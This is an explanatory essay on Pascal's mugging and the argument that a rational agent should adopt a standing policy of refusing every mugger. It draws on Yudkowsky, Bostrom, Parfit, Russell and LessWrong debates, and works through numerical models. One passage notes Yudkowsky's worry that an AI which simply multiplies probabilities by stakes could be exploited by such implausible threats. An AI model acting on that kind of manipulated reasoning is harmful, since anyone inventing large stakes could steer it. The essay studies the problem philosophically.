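# Refusing every mugger: the policy reply to Pascal's mugging

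## Pascal's mugging and the calculation that says to pay

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and makes a highly implausible threat or promise. One reply is that anyone willing to pay invites exploitation by every stranger who can make up such a story, so a rational agent should adopt a policy of never paying, however much a stranger says is at stake.

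The problem needs a reply because the standard theory of rational choice appears to favour paying. The theory says an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose buying a lottery ticket means giving up 1 unit of utility for a 1-in-10 chance of winning 20. That chance is worth 20 × 1/10 = 2 units, which is 1 more than the agent gives up, so the agent should buy the ticket even though it will probably lose.

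The problem arises when the agent's utility function (the rule that assigns a utility to each outcome) is unbounded, meaning that it has no finite limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Someone who values each extra day of happy life exactly as much as the last has an unbounded utility function. For such a person, a small probability of getting the prize is never enough reason to refuse to pay. If the price is c and the probability of getting the prize is p, then any prize worth more than c/p is worth the price, and an unbounded function always allows for such a prize. A bounded utility function, whose values all lie between two finite limits, allows for no such prize once p is small enough, which is why many people propose it as a remedy.

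The single-case calculation compares the expected utility of paying and refusing in one encounter, given that it is already happening. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in each situation the agent might meet. Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later act, even if that act looks worse when the time comes. A shopkeeper who never haggles has a policy, and he precommits to it if he signs a contract to forfeit a large sum should he ever haggle.

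### The threat: five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. For his claim to be true, our world would have to be a simulation inside a larger world with almost limitless computing power, and the stranger would have to be in touch with someone there.

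The number, 3^^^^3, is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation, where each additional arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents that many threes tall, and it has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow step, and the result is too large for any familiar comparison to convey.

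Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is wildly improbable, but the calculation depends on how fast the probability falls as the number of victims rises. He uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability (the probability before any evidence comes in). It measures simplicity by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates the hypothesis. The prior is 2 to the power of minus that length, so each extra bit halves it.

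It takes many bits to specify magic powers, an outside world and a stranger with access to both, so the prior probability of the whole story is minute. But those bits are needed whether the stranger threatens ten people or 3^^^^3, and the larger number adds very few more because a short program can compute it. Suppose that going from three arrows to four adds ten bits. The probability then falls by a factor of 1,024, while the death toll rises from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky's example is a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that by 3^^^^3 still gives approximately 3^^^^3.

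One could change the prior to also penalize hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. Yudkowsky considered this and called it a hack. The penalty would make the mugger's threat negligible, but it would also give us reason to suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real galaxies.

The single-case calculation depends on d, the probability that the people die if the target refuses minus the probability that they die if the target pays. Paying has the higher expected utility whenever d × 3^^^^3 deaths outweighs the loss of five dollars. Several commenters under the post questioned the value of d. One wrote that the stranger might kill the people even if he gets the money, or spare them even if he doesn't. Another observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could conceivably doom just as many people, but nobody refrains from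 typing it, because it could as easily save them.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine which computed the two probabilities would have no reason to find them exactly equal. Even a difference of 2 to the minus googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), multiplied by 3^^^^3, would leave a number barely distinguishable from 3^^^^3. The cancellation also looks fragile because someone's saying he will do a thing unless you pay is at least slight evidence that he will, whereas a random string of letters is not. Another commenter pointed out that it is easy to imagine a mugger who has made smaller demands before and always kept his word.

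Yudkowsky posed this problem as a worry about AI. A person would dismiss the stranger's claim, but for an AI that simply multiplies probabilities by stakes and compares the results, the claim might outweigh everything else.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different fix, which LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality, describes in its wiki entry on the problem. At most one person in 3^^^^3 can be in a position to decide the fate of that many others who have no such power in return. The prior probability of being that person should therefore shrink by a factor of roughly 3^^^^3, which would reduce d about as fast as the stakes grow. Unlike Hanson's proposal, the policy reply can leave the probabilities as they are, because it has the agent choose a rule for all such encounters instead of a single act.

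### The offer: a wallet for 1,000 quadrillion happy days

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the problem as a short dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician. The mugger threatens to shoot, but Pascal points out that the mugger has no gun. The mugger then offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will return tomorrow with double its value, or ten times as much.

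Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers to return 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, so he is promising 20,000, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of that is worth 20 livres. Pascal still refuses, because the 1-in-1,000 figure was for a modest promise. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres, or even to have that much money.

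So the mugger offers utility instead of money. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension", with magic powers that let him grant any finite amount of utility he chooses. Pascal is vulnerable to this offer because he maximises expected utility, his utility function is unbounded, and he counts 2,000 days of happy life as exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no discount for risk or delay. He assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion to the mugger having these powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger both having them and using them to keep whatever promise he makes tonight.

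The rest is arithmetic. Pascal's 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, and the two men call that 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, at one chance in 10 quadrillion, has an expected value of 1 util, so at the price of the wallet the deal would be exactly fair. The mugger then raises the promise to 1,000 quadrillion days:

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils

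The mugger tells Pascal that the deal offers a surplus of "nearly 100 Utils." Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to name one probability for any promise, "however extravagantly generous", before saying what the promise is. Had Pascal kept to the reasoning he used about the 20,000 livres, he could have let his credence fall as the offer grew. If his probability of receiving N days were, say, one half divided by N, every offer would have an expected value of half a util and he would turn them all down. In his 2007 version, Yudkowsky counters this reply by arguing that if probabilities depend on the length of descriptions, they cannot fall in proportion to numbers like 3^^^^3, because such numbers have short descriptions. This makes his version harder to dismiss than Bostrom's, at least for anyone who accepts Solomonoff induction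 or something close to it.

Bostrom's Pascal raises one last doubt, about infinity. He is thinking of Pascal's wager, the real Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer even if God's existence is unlikely. A well-known objection is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward the opposite behaviour, and if every option might bring an infinite reward, there is no basis for choosing between them. The mugger replies that his powers are strictly finite, and with finite quantities one option can be better by a definite amount. Not everyone agrees that this avoids the old objection. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) defends a "many muggers" response, on which an agent may discount the mugger's reward if refusing might bring many other, less conspicuous rewards. Like Hanson's penalty, this response keeps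 the single-case calculation and tries to correct it.

### Threats, offers and muggers who choose their targets

In the single-case calculation, the threat and the offer are the same problem. In each, the agent weighs a small price against a tiny probability of a vast difference in utility, whether that means averting a loss or winning a gain.

The two cases differ in how refusing compares with never having met the mugger. If Yudkowsky's mugger had never appeared, the target would have kept the five dollars and no lives would have depended on it. Refusing a genuine threat leaves the world unimaginably worse than that. In Bostrom's case, Pascal keeps his wallet whether he refuses the offer or never meets the mugger, so at worst he
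 misses out on a fortune by refusing.

Threats and offers also differ in the mugger's motives. Someone who makes a threat for money usually gains nothing from carrying it out once the target has refused. A strategic mugger, one who decides whether to approach a target by how that target is disposed to respond, has little reason to threaten someone he knows never pays, so the disposition to refuse can prevent the threat. With an offer, the same disposition turns away both frauds and real benefactors. The agent loses nothing by refusing a fraud but forfeits 1,000 quadrillion happy days by refusing a benefactor. Such benefactors are absurdly unlikely, but an agent with an unbounded utility function still has to multiply that tiny probability by the value of the happy days, which is how Pascal got into difficulty.

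Both stories have a mugger, but people often use the term "Pascal's mugging" more loosely. When XiXiDu (2014) asked LessWrong's readers about this in *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, a commenter, jimrandomh, replied that some had started applying the name to anything with a very low probability and a very high impact, which he thought missed the point. The narrower usage matters for the policy reply because a policy of refusal might deter a mugger, who can avoid people who won't pay, but it cannot deter an asteroid. Some cases fall in between. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger approaches Pascal's descendant with research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. A person is still asking for money, but the vast stakes no longer depend on magic powers that the person claims to have.

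### Where the policy reply came from

Neither of the two founding texts sets out the policy reply. Yudkowsky comes closest when he wonders why paying seems so unreasonable and asks, among other questions, whether he has an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make". He does not develop this into a rule or argue that such a rule would be rational. He ends the post by saying that he has no satisfactory resolution and would welcome one from any philosophers reading. Bostrom's dialogue ends once Pascal has paid, and it offers no solution either.

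The reply developed in the comments under Yudkowsky's post and in later posts by others. One commenter noted that a policy of paying attention to such muggings would encourage others to use them for manipulation, and might even interfere with responding to a real threat. Another suggested that the agent should compute the expected utility of following a rule, and that a rule of giving in would leave it "utterly vulnerable" to anyone who claimed to control enough suffering. In the academic literature, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld what has happened, and they discuss how far Pascal could plan to avoid future muggings by allowing for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Like a policy, such a plan is made in advance, but it starts from Pascal's fallibility rather than the incentives of potential muggers.

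The commenter who proposed evaluating the rule accepted that the calculation might still favour paying, even after counting all the harm that exploiters could do. In that case, the commenter wrote, perhaps being vulnerable to such threats really is correct, however absurd it seems.

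## Why a policy of never paying looks better

How a person responds to one mugger affects how many others come. Suppose a man pays a mugger five dollars to save 3^^^^3 people, and others hear about it. Anyone can make up such a story and the man can't check it, so nearly everyone who approaches him will be bluffing, and each payment encourages the next bluffer. If people know instead that he never pays, bluffers have no reason to approach him and will try somebody else.

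A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a person's chance of meeting such a mugger depends on how that person responds to them. The single-case calculation leaves this out because it starts with the mugger already there. Someone who is "the type to pay up" will meet far more muggers than there are beings who can really create and torture vast populations. The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* chooses his target this way, offering the happy days only after checking that his victim is the M. Pascal he has heard about, a committed maximiser of expected utility.

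A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* refused to pay, arguing that if absurdly unlikely threats could dominate decisions, anyone could "yank my chain just by making a few unfounded assertions" with big enough numbers in them. Once word got around, there would be no acceptable outcomes left. Paying people with unverifiable stories also leaves less money for ordinary dangers. The commenter imagined a victim with a $20 bill and two muggers who each want $10. One has a crude home-made pistol, and the other is unarmed but claims that a sniper friend is probably watching. A victim who pays both has no bus fare and must walk home at night through a bad part of town, where a third mugger may be waiting.

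A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* observed that a mugger who can get five dollars by naming a large number can also get a house by naming a larger one. On another LessWrong post, a commenter calculated that someone with all the money in the world, paying $10 a time for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a reward, would be about 94% likely to run out before winning. An expected-utility maximiser would accept a 6% chance of success if the reward were large enough, so this calculation alone wouldn't persuade them to stop paying. The exploitation argument is harder for them to dismiss because it concerns losses that a different policy would have prevented.

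### When refusing deters muggers

A reputation can deter muggers only if they have some way to tell who pays. Bostrom's mugger relies on what he has heard, but email fraudsters usually know nothing about the people they write to. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* treats their choice of victim as a problem of distinguishing people who will eventually pay from people who will waste the scammer's time. An outlandish story helps to separate them, because most people delete the email at once and the few who reply are the most likely to fall for the rest of the con (Popular Science, *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason*, 2012).

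Herley also found that as potential victims become rarer, the share of them that scammers can profitably attack drops dramatically. If the same holds for Pascal's muggers, each person who refuses makes mugging slightly less worthwhile, which gives others some protection. But scammers still send the first email to everybody because it costs them almost nothing, and a Pascal's mugger needs only a sentence or two to make his demand. A reputation for refusing may therefore prevent repeated demands but not the first one.

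The muggers must also be strategic. Bluffers are, because they only want the money. A being who could simulate 3^^^^3 people may have no use for five dollars, and if he makes the threat out of cruelty or curiosity, he may not care whether his target ever pays. So the policy works best against muggers who would not have carried out their threats anyway. It is still useful, because those muggers would have taken most of the payments.

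Finally, the agent must actually refuse when mugged, which may be difficult for someone who judges each act by its consequences. The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats whatever the consequences. The man with the bomb would then have no reason to threaten him, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

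Parfit wrote the story as an objection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that it is rational to act on a disposition if having it is in our interests. Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. He later revised his view so that people need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make their lives worse. Parfit thought it could be rational to become a threat-ignorer and still irrational to ignore this threat.

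Someone who agrees with Parfit and can reconsider at the last moment will hand over the coconut. A mugger who foresees this has no reason to stay away, so the agent loses the benefit of the policy. Precommitment is meant to solve this problem. In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does, so he knows threats are now useless. But while the drug lasts, the man also beats his children and burns his manuscripts. Few people have a reliable way to bind themselves that does little harm.

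### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how a policy of refusing can be better even when paying looks better in each encounter. Let V be the size of the harm, in units of utility. Let qR be the chance that somebody carries out the harm during the agent's life if the agent always refuses, and qP the same chance if the agent always pays. Let c be the cost of one payment, and B the number of extra payments a payer makes.

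A refuser's expected loss over a lifetime is qR × V. A payer's is qP × V, plus B × c for the payments. Refusing is therefore the better policy if

(qR − qP) × V < B × c

The left side is the extra harm the agent should expect from refusing, and the right side is the amount the agent saves.

In an ordinary case of blackmail, with invented numbers, strangers claim to have embarrassing photographs of a man and demand money to keep them private. Each payment would lower his utility by 1 unit, and publication would lower it by 5,000. Each stranger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having the photographs and publishing them if the man refuses. If he pays, they never publish. He will meet 20 such strangers in his life if he is known to pay, but only one if he is known to refuse.

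Once a stranger has made his demand, refusing carries an expected loss of 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, while paying costs 1, so the man should pay if he considers only this demand. Over a lifetime, however, a policy of paying costs him 20 units, while a policy of refusing exposes him to only one demand, with an expected loss of 5. He should therefore adopt the policy of refusing.

The result depends on how many muggers the refusals deter:

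| Muggers a refuser meets | Expected loss from always refusing | Expected loss from always paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | about 20 | 20 |
| 20 | about 99 | 20 |

If refusing deters nobody, the man is much better off paying all 20 strangers. Repetition alone doesn't make paying a mistake, because each payment of 1 averts an expected loss of 5. Refusing is better only if his reputation keeps away more than about 16 of the 20.

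The example favors paying because it assumes that blackmailers never publish the photographs once they are paid. Suppose instead that 1 in 10,000 publishes them anyway. A man who pays 20 blackmailers then has about a 0.2% chance of exposure, twice the refuser's 0.1%, so he would be worse off than the refuser even if the payments cost him nothing.

It also assumes that all 20 strangers are equally likely to have the photographs, but a reputation for paying would mostly attract bluffers. If 19 of the 20 were certainly bluffing, and the man couldn't tell which, the chance that a given stranger was a real danger would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. Paying that stranger would avert an expected loss of only 0.25, less than the price. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about Pascal's mugging, arguing that if someone is visibly vulnerable, muggers will come whether or not any of them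 has magic powers, so their coming is no longer evidence that one of them does. A man who knew he had a reputation for paying might then refuse on the single-case calculation alone, without needing a policy.

In all these variations, the saving, B × c, stays the same however large V becomes. This matters a great deal when the mugger threatens 3^^^^3 people instead of one man's privacy.

### Treating the mugging as blackmail

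In 2022 a LessWrong commenter argued that Pascal's mugging is a case of blackmail, and that the way to deal with blackmail is never to pay, whatever the threat. The commenter believed that an agent who multiplies probabilities by utilities "and properly accounts for the game theory" will refuse, but admitted having no mathematical proof.

The commenter compared people who pay the mugger with a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver can tell whether he will pay for the lift once they reach town, and will take him only if so. A hitchhiker who would see no reason to pay once safe gets left behind, though he would have been much better off as someone who pays. The hitchhiker should pay and the blackmail victim should refuse, but in both cases other people respond to what the agent would do later, so the agent can do worse by waiting and then choosing whatever looks best at the time. Updateless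 decision theory (UDT) is one attempt to make this reasoning exact. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior probabilities, whatever it has since observed.

The photographs example partly supports the commenter. Considering the game theory does change the answer there, but only because the refusals deter most of the blackmailers. Yudkowsky also didn't think of the problem as essentially one of blackmail. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 post in which the mugger offers to save lives and threatens nobody, he wrote that he had failed to make clear in 2007 that the difficulty also arises in situations without a mugger.

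Other policies also discourage bluffers. Another commenter on LessWrong recommended investigating whether a threat is credible before deciding, and noted that a real blackmailer has reason to help, since he wants his victim to believe him. As an example, the commenter threatened to blow up the sun unless the reader gave $100 to the EFF, a digital rights charity. The reader refused, but agreed that seeing the moon blown up first would change the answer. Paying only on strong evidence would turn away nearly all bluffers and still let the agent give in to someone with proven powers. But it also encourages strategic muggers with such powers to demonstrate them and collect.

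### Offers are harder to refuse by policy

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from October 2010, distinguished Yudkowsky's threat from Bostrom's offer. It treated the threat as a problem in decision theory that disappears if you "precommit to ignore all threats of blackmail and only accept positive-sum trades", meaning trades that leave the two sides better off in total. Bostrom's mugger appears to offer such a trade, an enormous number of happy days in return for a wallet, so this precommitment gives Pascal no reason to turn him down. The post concluded that Pascal's difficulty is epistemic, because he needs to know what probability to give the mugger's promise.

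The philosopher Peter Baumann had suggested that this probability should fall as the promise grows. The post rejected this because the mugger would use the same magic to keep any promise, large or small. One commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose you give the mugger a 1-in-10^30 chance of keeping any promise, and he then promises to do an easy card trick. You would now put the chance at something like 80%, so the original figure can't have been right for every promise.

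The exploitation argument has some force against offers. A commenter on this post warned that if you give the mugger $10, anyone in the world can take $10 from you as often as they like "using the same logic". But if you always refuse, you also turn away real benefactors.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose each of 20 strangers asks for 1 unit and promises 5,000, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of delivering. Someone who pays them all spends 20 and can expect to receive 100, a net gain of 80. A refuser gets nothing, however many strangers his reputation keeps away. Refusing is the better policy only if most of the 20 are frauds attracted by the payer's reputation. If only one stranger has that 1-in-1,000 chance and the rest have none, the payer can expect to receive just 5, for an expected loss of 15.

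A blanket refusal can also mean missing good offers in ordinary life. One LessWrong commenter remembered a television programme in which a man dressed as a tramp offered people $20 in the street, and everyone ignored him. The commenter accepted that ignoring such offers is safest for people who can't evaluate them properly or don't want to make the effort, but wondered whether a more careful agent could do better.

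### The scam as a two-move game

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* proposed a way to refuse offers without appealing to reputation. Suppose an email arrives from a Nigerian prince who promises a very large reward, Y dollars, in return for an advance of $5. In this two-move game, the recipient first decides whether to pay. If he does, the prince decides whether to send the reward or disappear with the money.

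To solve the game, one works backwards from the last move. The prince already has the $5 and would only lose by sending Y, so he keeps the money. The recipient can foresee this and so shouldn't pay. The size of Y makes no difference, because the prince will never send it. The commenter thought the same analysis covers Pascal's mugger, and that only three facts matter: the offer is unsolicited, it comes from a stranger against whom the victim has no redress, and the stranger can take the money without giving anything verifiable in return.

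This is good advice about email, and it explains why people feel able to dismiss the mugger before they have thought about the size of his promise. But it depends on knowing what the other player wants. Another commenter replied that it is only "an approximation" to say the prince won't pay, because there is a very slim chance that he has a strict code of honesty and keeps his word even at his own expense. In most games one can safely ignore so small a chance, but in Pascal's mugging, the commenter wrote, "very, very, very, unlikely" works differently from "no chance at all".

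Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the prince is honest and able to pay. If the recipient values each dollar equally, then sending the $5 is worthwhile whenever the prince promises more than $5 trillion, and he can promise any amount.

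## Whether the policy answers the single offer

In the blackmail example, refusing was the better policy as long as (qR − qP) × V, the extra harm to expect from refusing, was less than B × c, the amount saved. A Pascal's mugger can make V, the harm he threatens, as large as he likes. Suppose qR is 10^-16, the one-in-10-quadrillion chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger, and qP is 0, because nobody who pays ever comes to harm. If the mugger threatens a harm of 10^18 units, the expected harm from a policy of refusing is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 units, which is more than the 20 units saved by not paying 20 muggers 1 unit each.

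A known payer might lose more than 20 units, since muggers could keep coming until they had taken everything he owned, but he can't lose more than that. If his possessions are worth a million units, paying becomes the better policy once V passes 10^22, and a mugger can name 10^23 as easily as 10^18.

This problem came up in the comments on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, for the defender of refusal who had warned that a mugger could demand a house as easily as five dollars, or even lifelong control over his victim. Another commenter asked for a calculation showing whether the expected loss from repeated exploitation is greater than the expected loss from refusing a mugger who might be telling the truth. The defender replied that letting a stranger make your next two decisions for a million dollars is a good deal if you are choosing between pie and cake, but a disaster if you are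 deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles. The defender added that defying muggers should make further muggings less likely, provided the muggers want what they ask for. The critic repeated that the request was for a calculation, and said that the billions of people missiles could kill are nowhere near comparable to 3^^^^3 lives, even when those lives are multiplied by any conceivable probability.

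One of the defender's arguments does get stronger as the stakes rise. Someone who pays every mugger may not have five dollars left when one with a real threat arrives, so a policy of paying also carries some risk of the full harm V. This is a good reason to save money for the most credible mugger, but an agent who always refuses will never pay him either. Another commenter added that there might be another mugger just around the corner who will offer 4^^^4 units of utility for your last $5, so an agent who takes such possibilities seriously can always imagine a better use for the money.

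The policy reply has a better answer if a policy of paying makes the harm more likely. Then qP is greater than qR, the left side of the inequality is negative, and refusing is better however large V is. If a payer meets 20 muggers and a refuser meets one, qP is greater whenever a mugger is more than a twentieth as likely to do the harm after a payment as after a refusal. But that assumes a reputation for paying attracts muggers with real powers as well as bluffers. If it attracts only bluffers, payers and refusers meet the same number of dangerous muggers, and the better policy depends on whether a dangerous mugger is more likely to kill after a payment or after a refusal. The mugger's own words are at least slight evidence that refusing is more dangerous.

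At these stakes, a tiny error in the probabilities can reverse the verdict. Let qR be 10^-16 and V be 10^30. If qP is 1% lower than qR, paying averts an expected loss of 10^12 units. If qP is 1% higher, paying adds an expected loss of the same size. Nobody can estimate to within 1% how likely a trans-dimensional magician is to be honest. The policy reply can therefore justify refusing at any stakes only if we already know which of the two probabilities is larger.

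### Planning ahead for more offers

Russell uses a dialogue to ask whether Pascal would do better to decide in advance. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on expected-utility maximisers with unbounded utility functions. The muggers ask each victim to estimate the chance that they are honest, then promise enough happy days to make the deal attractive. Pascal agrees to choose a plan now, judge it by his present expectations, and bind himself to it even if he later changes his mind.

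Pascal plans to pay. Tomorrow's mugger might look more or less trustworthy than today's, but for each way he might look, Pascal already has a probability p that such a man would be honest. The mugger will offer u happy days for a wallet worth 1 util. Whenever p × u is greater than 1, accepting has the higher expected utility by Pascal's present standards as well as tomorrow's, so his best plan is to accept in every such case.

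This reasoning assumes that Pascal's plan doesn't affect which muggers he meets, but Arnauld's gang seeks out people who pay. Pascal is delighted to hear about the gang because he expects to profit from every deal. Frauds attracted by his reputation needn't change his mind either. If they made each mugger 20 times less likely to be honest, p would fall from 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-18, and any promise above 2 × 10^17 days would still be worth accepting. Deterrence can protect Pascal from a mugger whose promises are fixed, but this gang hears his probability before setting its promise.

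Arnauld then suggests that Pascal might misjudge p in a dark alley, and that mistaking 10^-19 for 10^-16 could make a bad deal look good. In the first model they consider, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he guesses at random, and the average chance is about 5 × 10^-17 whatever he guesses. The mugger offers a 50% return based on Pascal's estimate of p, so p × u = 1.5.

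If Pascal guesses the higher figure, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. Pascal currently values that at only about 0.75 utils, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth more than 7,500 utils. So Pascal should refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. Correcting for a high guess only roughly halves his estimate, so he should still accept an offer that looks to be worth 100 utils.

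The second model lets Pascal's judgment be better than random. His errors are symmetrical in orders of magnitude, so he is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. Such guesses are too high on average. For example, the mean of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is 3.7 times the middle value. Pascal is about 95% confident that a mugger's true probability lies between 10^-20 and 10^-12, and his errors have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Arnauld calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225. He would then refuse a mugger who offers a 100-fold return, but not one who offers a 1,000-fold return.

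Even this modest protection is doubtful. The correct average depends heavily on the slim chance that the true probability is thousands of times higher than Pascal's estimate. The exact average for the distributions Arnauld describes is about 2.6 × 10^-12, so no reduction is warranted. Arnauld also admits that the discount will always be finite, so there will always be some offers that Pascal should plan to accept. A mugger can offset any finite allowance for mistakes by promising more.

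### When nobody is making the offer

Deterrence also works only when there is someone to deter. The defender of refusal in the comments on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* made an exception for "Pascal's Meteor", a unique danger with no mind behind it, and thought it could be reasonable to give five dollars toward deflecting one. The defender would probably also pay a mugger who, unlike all previous muggers, appeared out of thin air, because that demand was unlikely to be repeated. This is a large concession because any mugger can claim that his offer is unique.

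The same commenter imagined receiving a message of four garbled letters. One of the 26^4, or 456,976, possible originals is "PMUG", short for a Pascal's mugging. Dividing the probability by half a million hardly matters when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, so anyone who would pay the mugger should also send money to whoever sent the letters, and to an unknown caller after a dropped phone call. The commenter meant this as an argument against paying, but it also shows that the calculation can go wrong before anyone has made a threat.

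The victim of a real mugger can at least test the mugger's sincerity. In *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging*, Pentashagon (2013) imagined a mugger who charges $5 to run a computer program of the victim's choice and gives the victim one unit of utility for every bit the program writes before it halts. The largest possible reward grows faster with the program's length than any function a computer can calculate, so no computable discount can offset it. But the victim can ask the mugger to lend him the $5, to be repaid with astronomical interest out of the winnings. A mugger who refuses is acting as if his own promise has no chance of coming true, and Pentashagon asked why the victim shouldn't do the same.

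A commenter called Kindly replied that "the scariest version of Pascal's mugging is the mugger-less one." Even before Kindly commented, a reader could have formed the hypothesis that sending Kindly $5 would save 3^^^3 people from torture and get them candy instead. The agent needs some reason to think that none of the countless hypotheses like this has enough expected utility to matter. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the core of the problem. Another commenter, Paul Crowley, concluded that "this rules out game-theoretic solutions," which include the policy reply. A mugger who learns that an agent always refuses may look for someone else, but in this version there is no mugger to respond to the policy.

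The probabilities don't have to be obscure, either. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds long shots out of coin flips. Suppose you are indifferent between saving any given number of people for certain and saving twice as many if a coin lands heads. You should then be indifferent between saving one person for certain and saving 128 people if seven coins in a row land heads, a chance of about 0.8%. If your utility function is unbounded, there is always a prize good enough to justify one more flip. After 60 flips the chance of winning is below one in a quintillion, but you would still give up a guaranteed good for the gamble. In the essay's account, Pascal's mugging adds an adversary to this more basic problem. Nobody is cheating in the coin-flip version, so a reputation for refusing achieves nothing.

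Russell's dialogue ends with a more practical case. Arnauld imagines donors in the 21st century choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project that would help far more people if it worked. They are trying to estimate how much good they can do, and no mugger is picking the numbers to exploit them. Arnauld suggests that they scale down their estimates for long shots if they tend to overestimate small probabilities. That is also a policy, and often a sensible one, but it protects the donors from their own errors rather than from other people.

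### Precommitment as a "bandaid"

A LessWrong post from 2012 rejected both paying and precommitment. It imagined a world of expected-utility maximisers, each able to demand that another work for it forever or suffer an enormous loss. Everyone would hurry to make the demand first, and a single radio broadcast might enslave distant civilizations. The post treated this as proof that something is wrong with an agent who pays. But it described an agreement to ignore muggers as unstable, "a bandaid that's not addressing the heart of the issue", because the same reasoning might fail in other, unforeseen situations.

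Instability is a problem for an agent who can reconsider at the last moment, like Parfit's threat-ignorer. Russell's Pascal can bind himself to any plan he likes, but he binds himself to paying, because he chooses his commitment by the same calculation that leads him to hand over his wallet. The complaint about a bandaid is therefore right about the underlying fault, even where the commitment would hold.

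### Replies that change the calculation

Other replies leave reputation aside and dispute the numbers in the calculation for a single offer. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, separates a flaw in how the agent forms beliefs from the question of how to treat unlikely events with large payoffs, and proposes a prior that would limit the agent's losses. Yudkowsky's leverage penalty and the "many muggers" response also change the agent's expectations, so they apply even to an offer that will never be repeated.

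Yudkowsky's leverage penalty, which he set out in 2013, builds on Hanson's proposal to divide the prior probability of affecting N people by about N. The expected number of lives saved then stays at about one, however many the mugger promises. Saving one life would still be worth paying five dollars, so Yudkowsky kept the usual penalty for complexity, which lowers the expected value further. He also thought that with both penalties, the agent's expected utilities would add up to a finite total.

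The main difficulty arises when the mugger provides evidence. Suppose he offers to save a googolplex of lives and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. An agent who began with a probability of one in a googolplex would need on the order of a googol bits of evidence to believe him, far more than a human brain could take in. For the same reason, the agent would have to reject a well-supported theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

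Yudkowsky found a partial solution. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion/N, and paying saves an expected billion lives. The agent should then hand over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky thought this seemed "overly clever" and considered the problem still open. The penalty also depends on the number of people affected, so it does little against Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to Pascal himself.

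Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan defend the "many muggers" response in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger suggests to the mugger that somebody else from the Seventh Dimension might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. That is absurdly unlikely, but so is the mugger's story. The mugger has pointed out the remote rewards for paying but left out the remote rewards for refusing. Once Pascal includes both, he can match each reward for paying with an equally likely reward of the same size for refusing, and they cancel.

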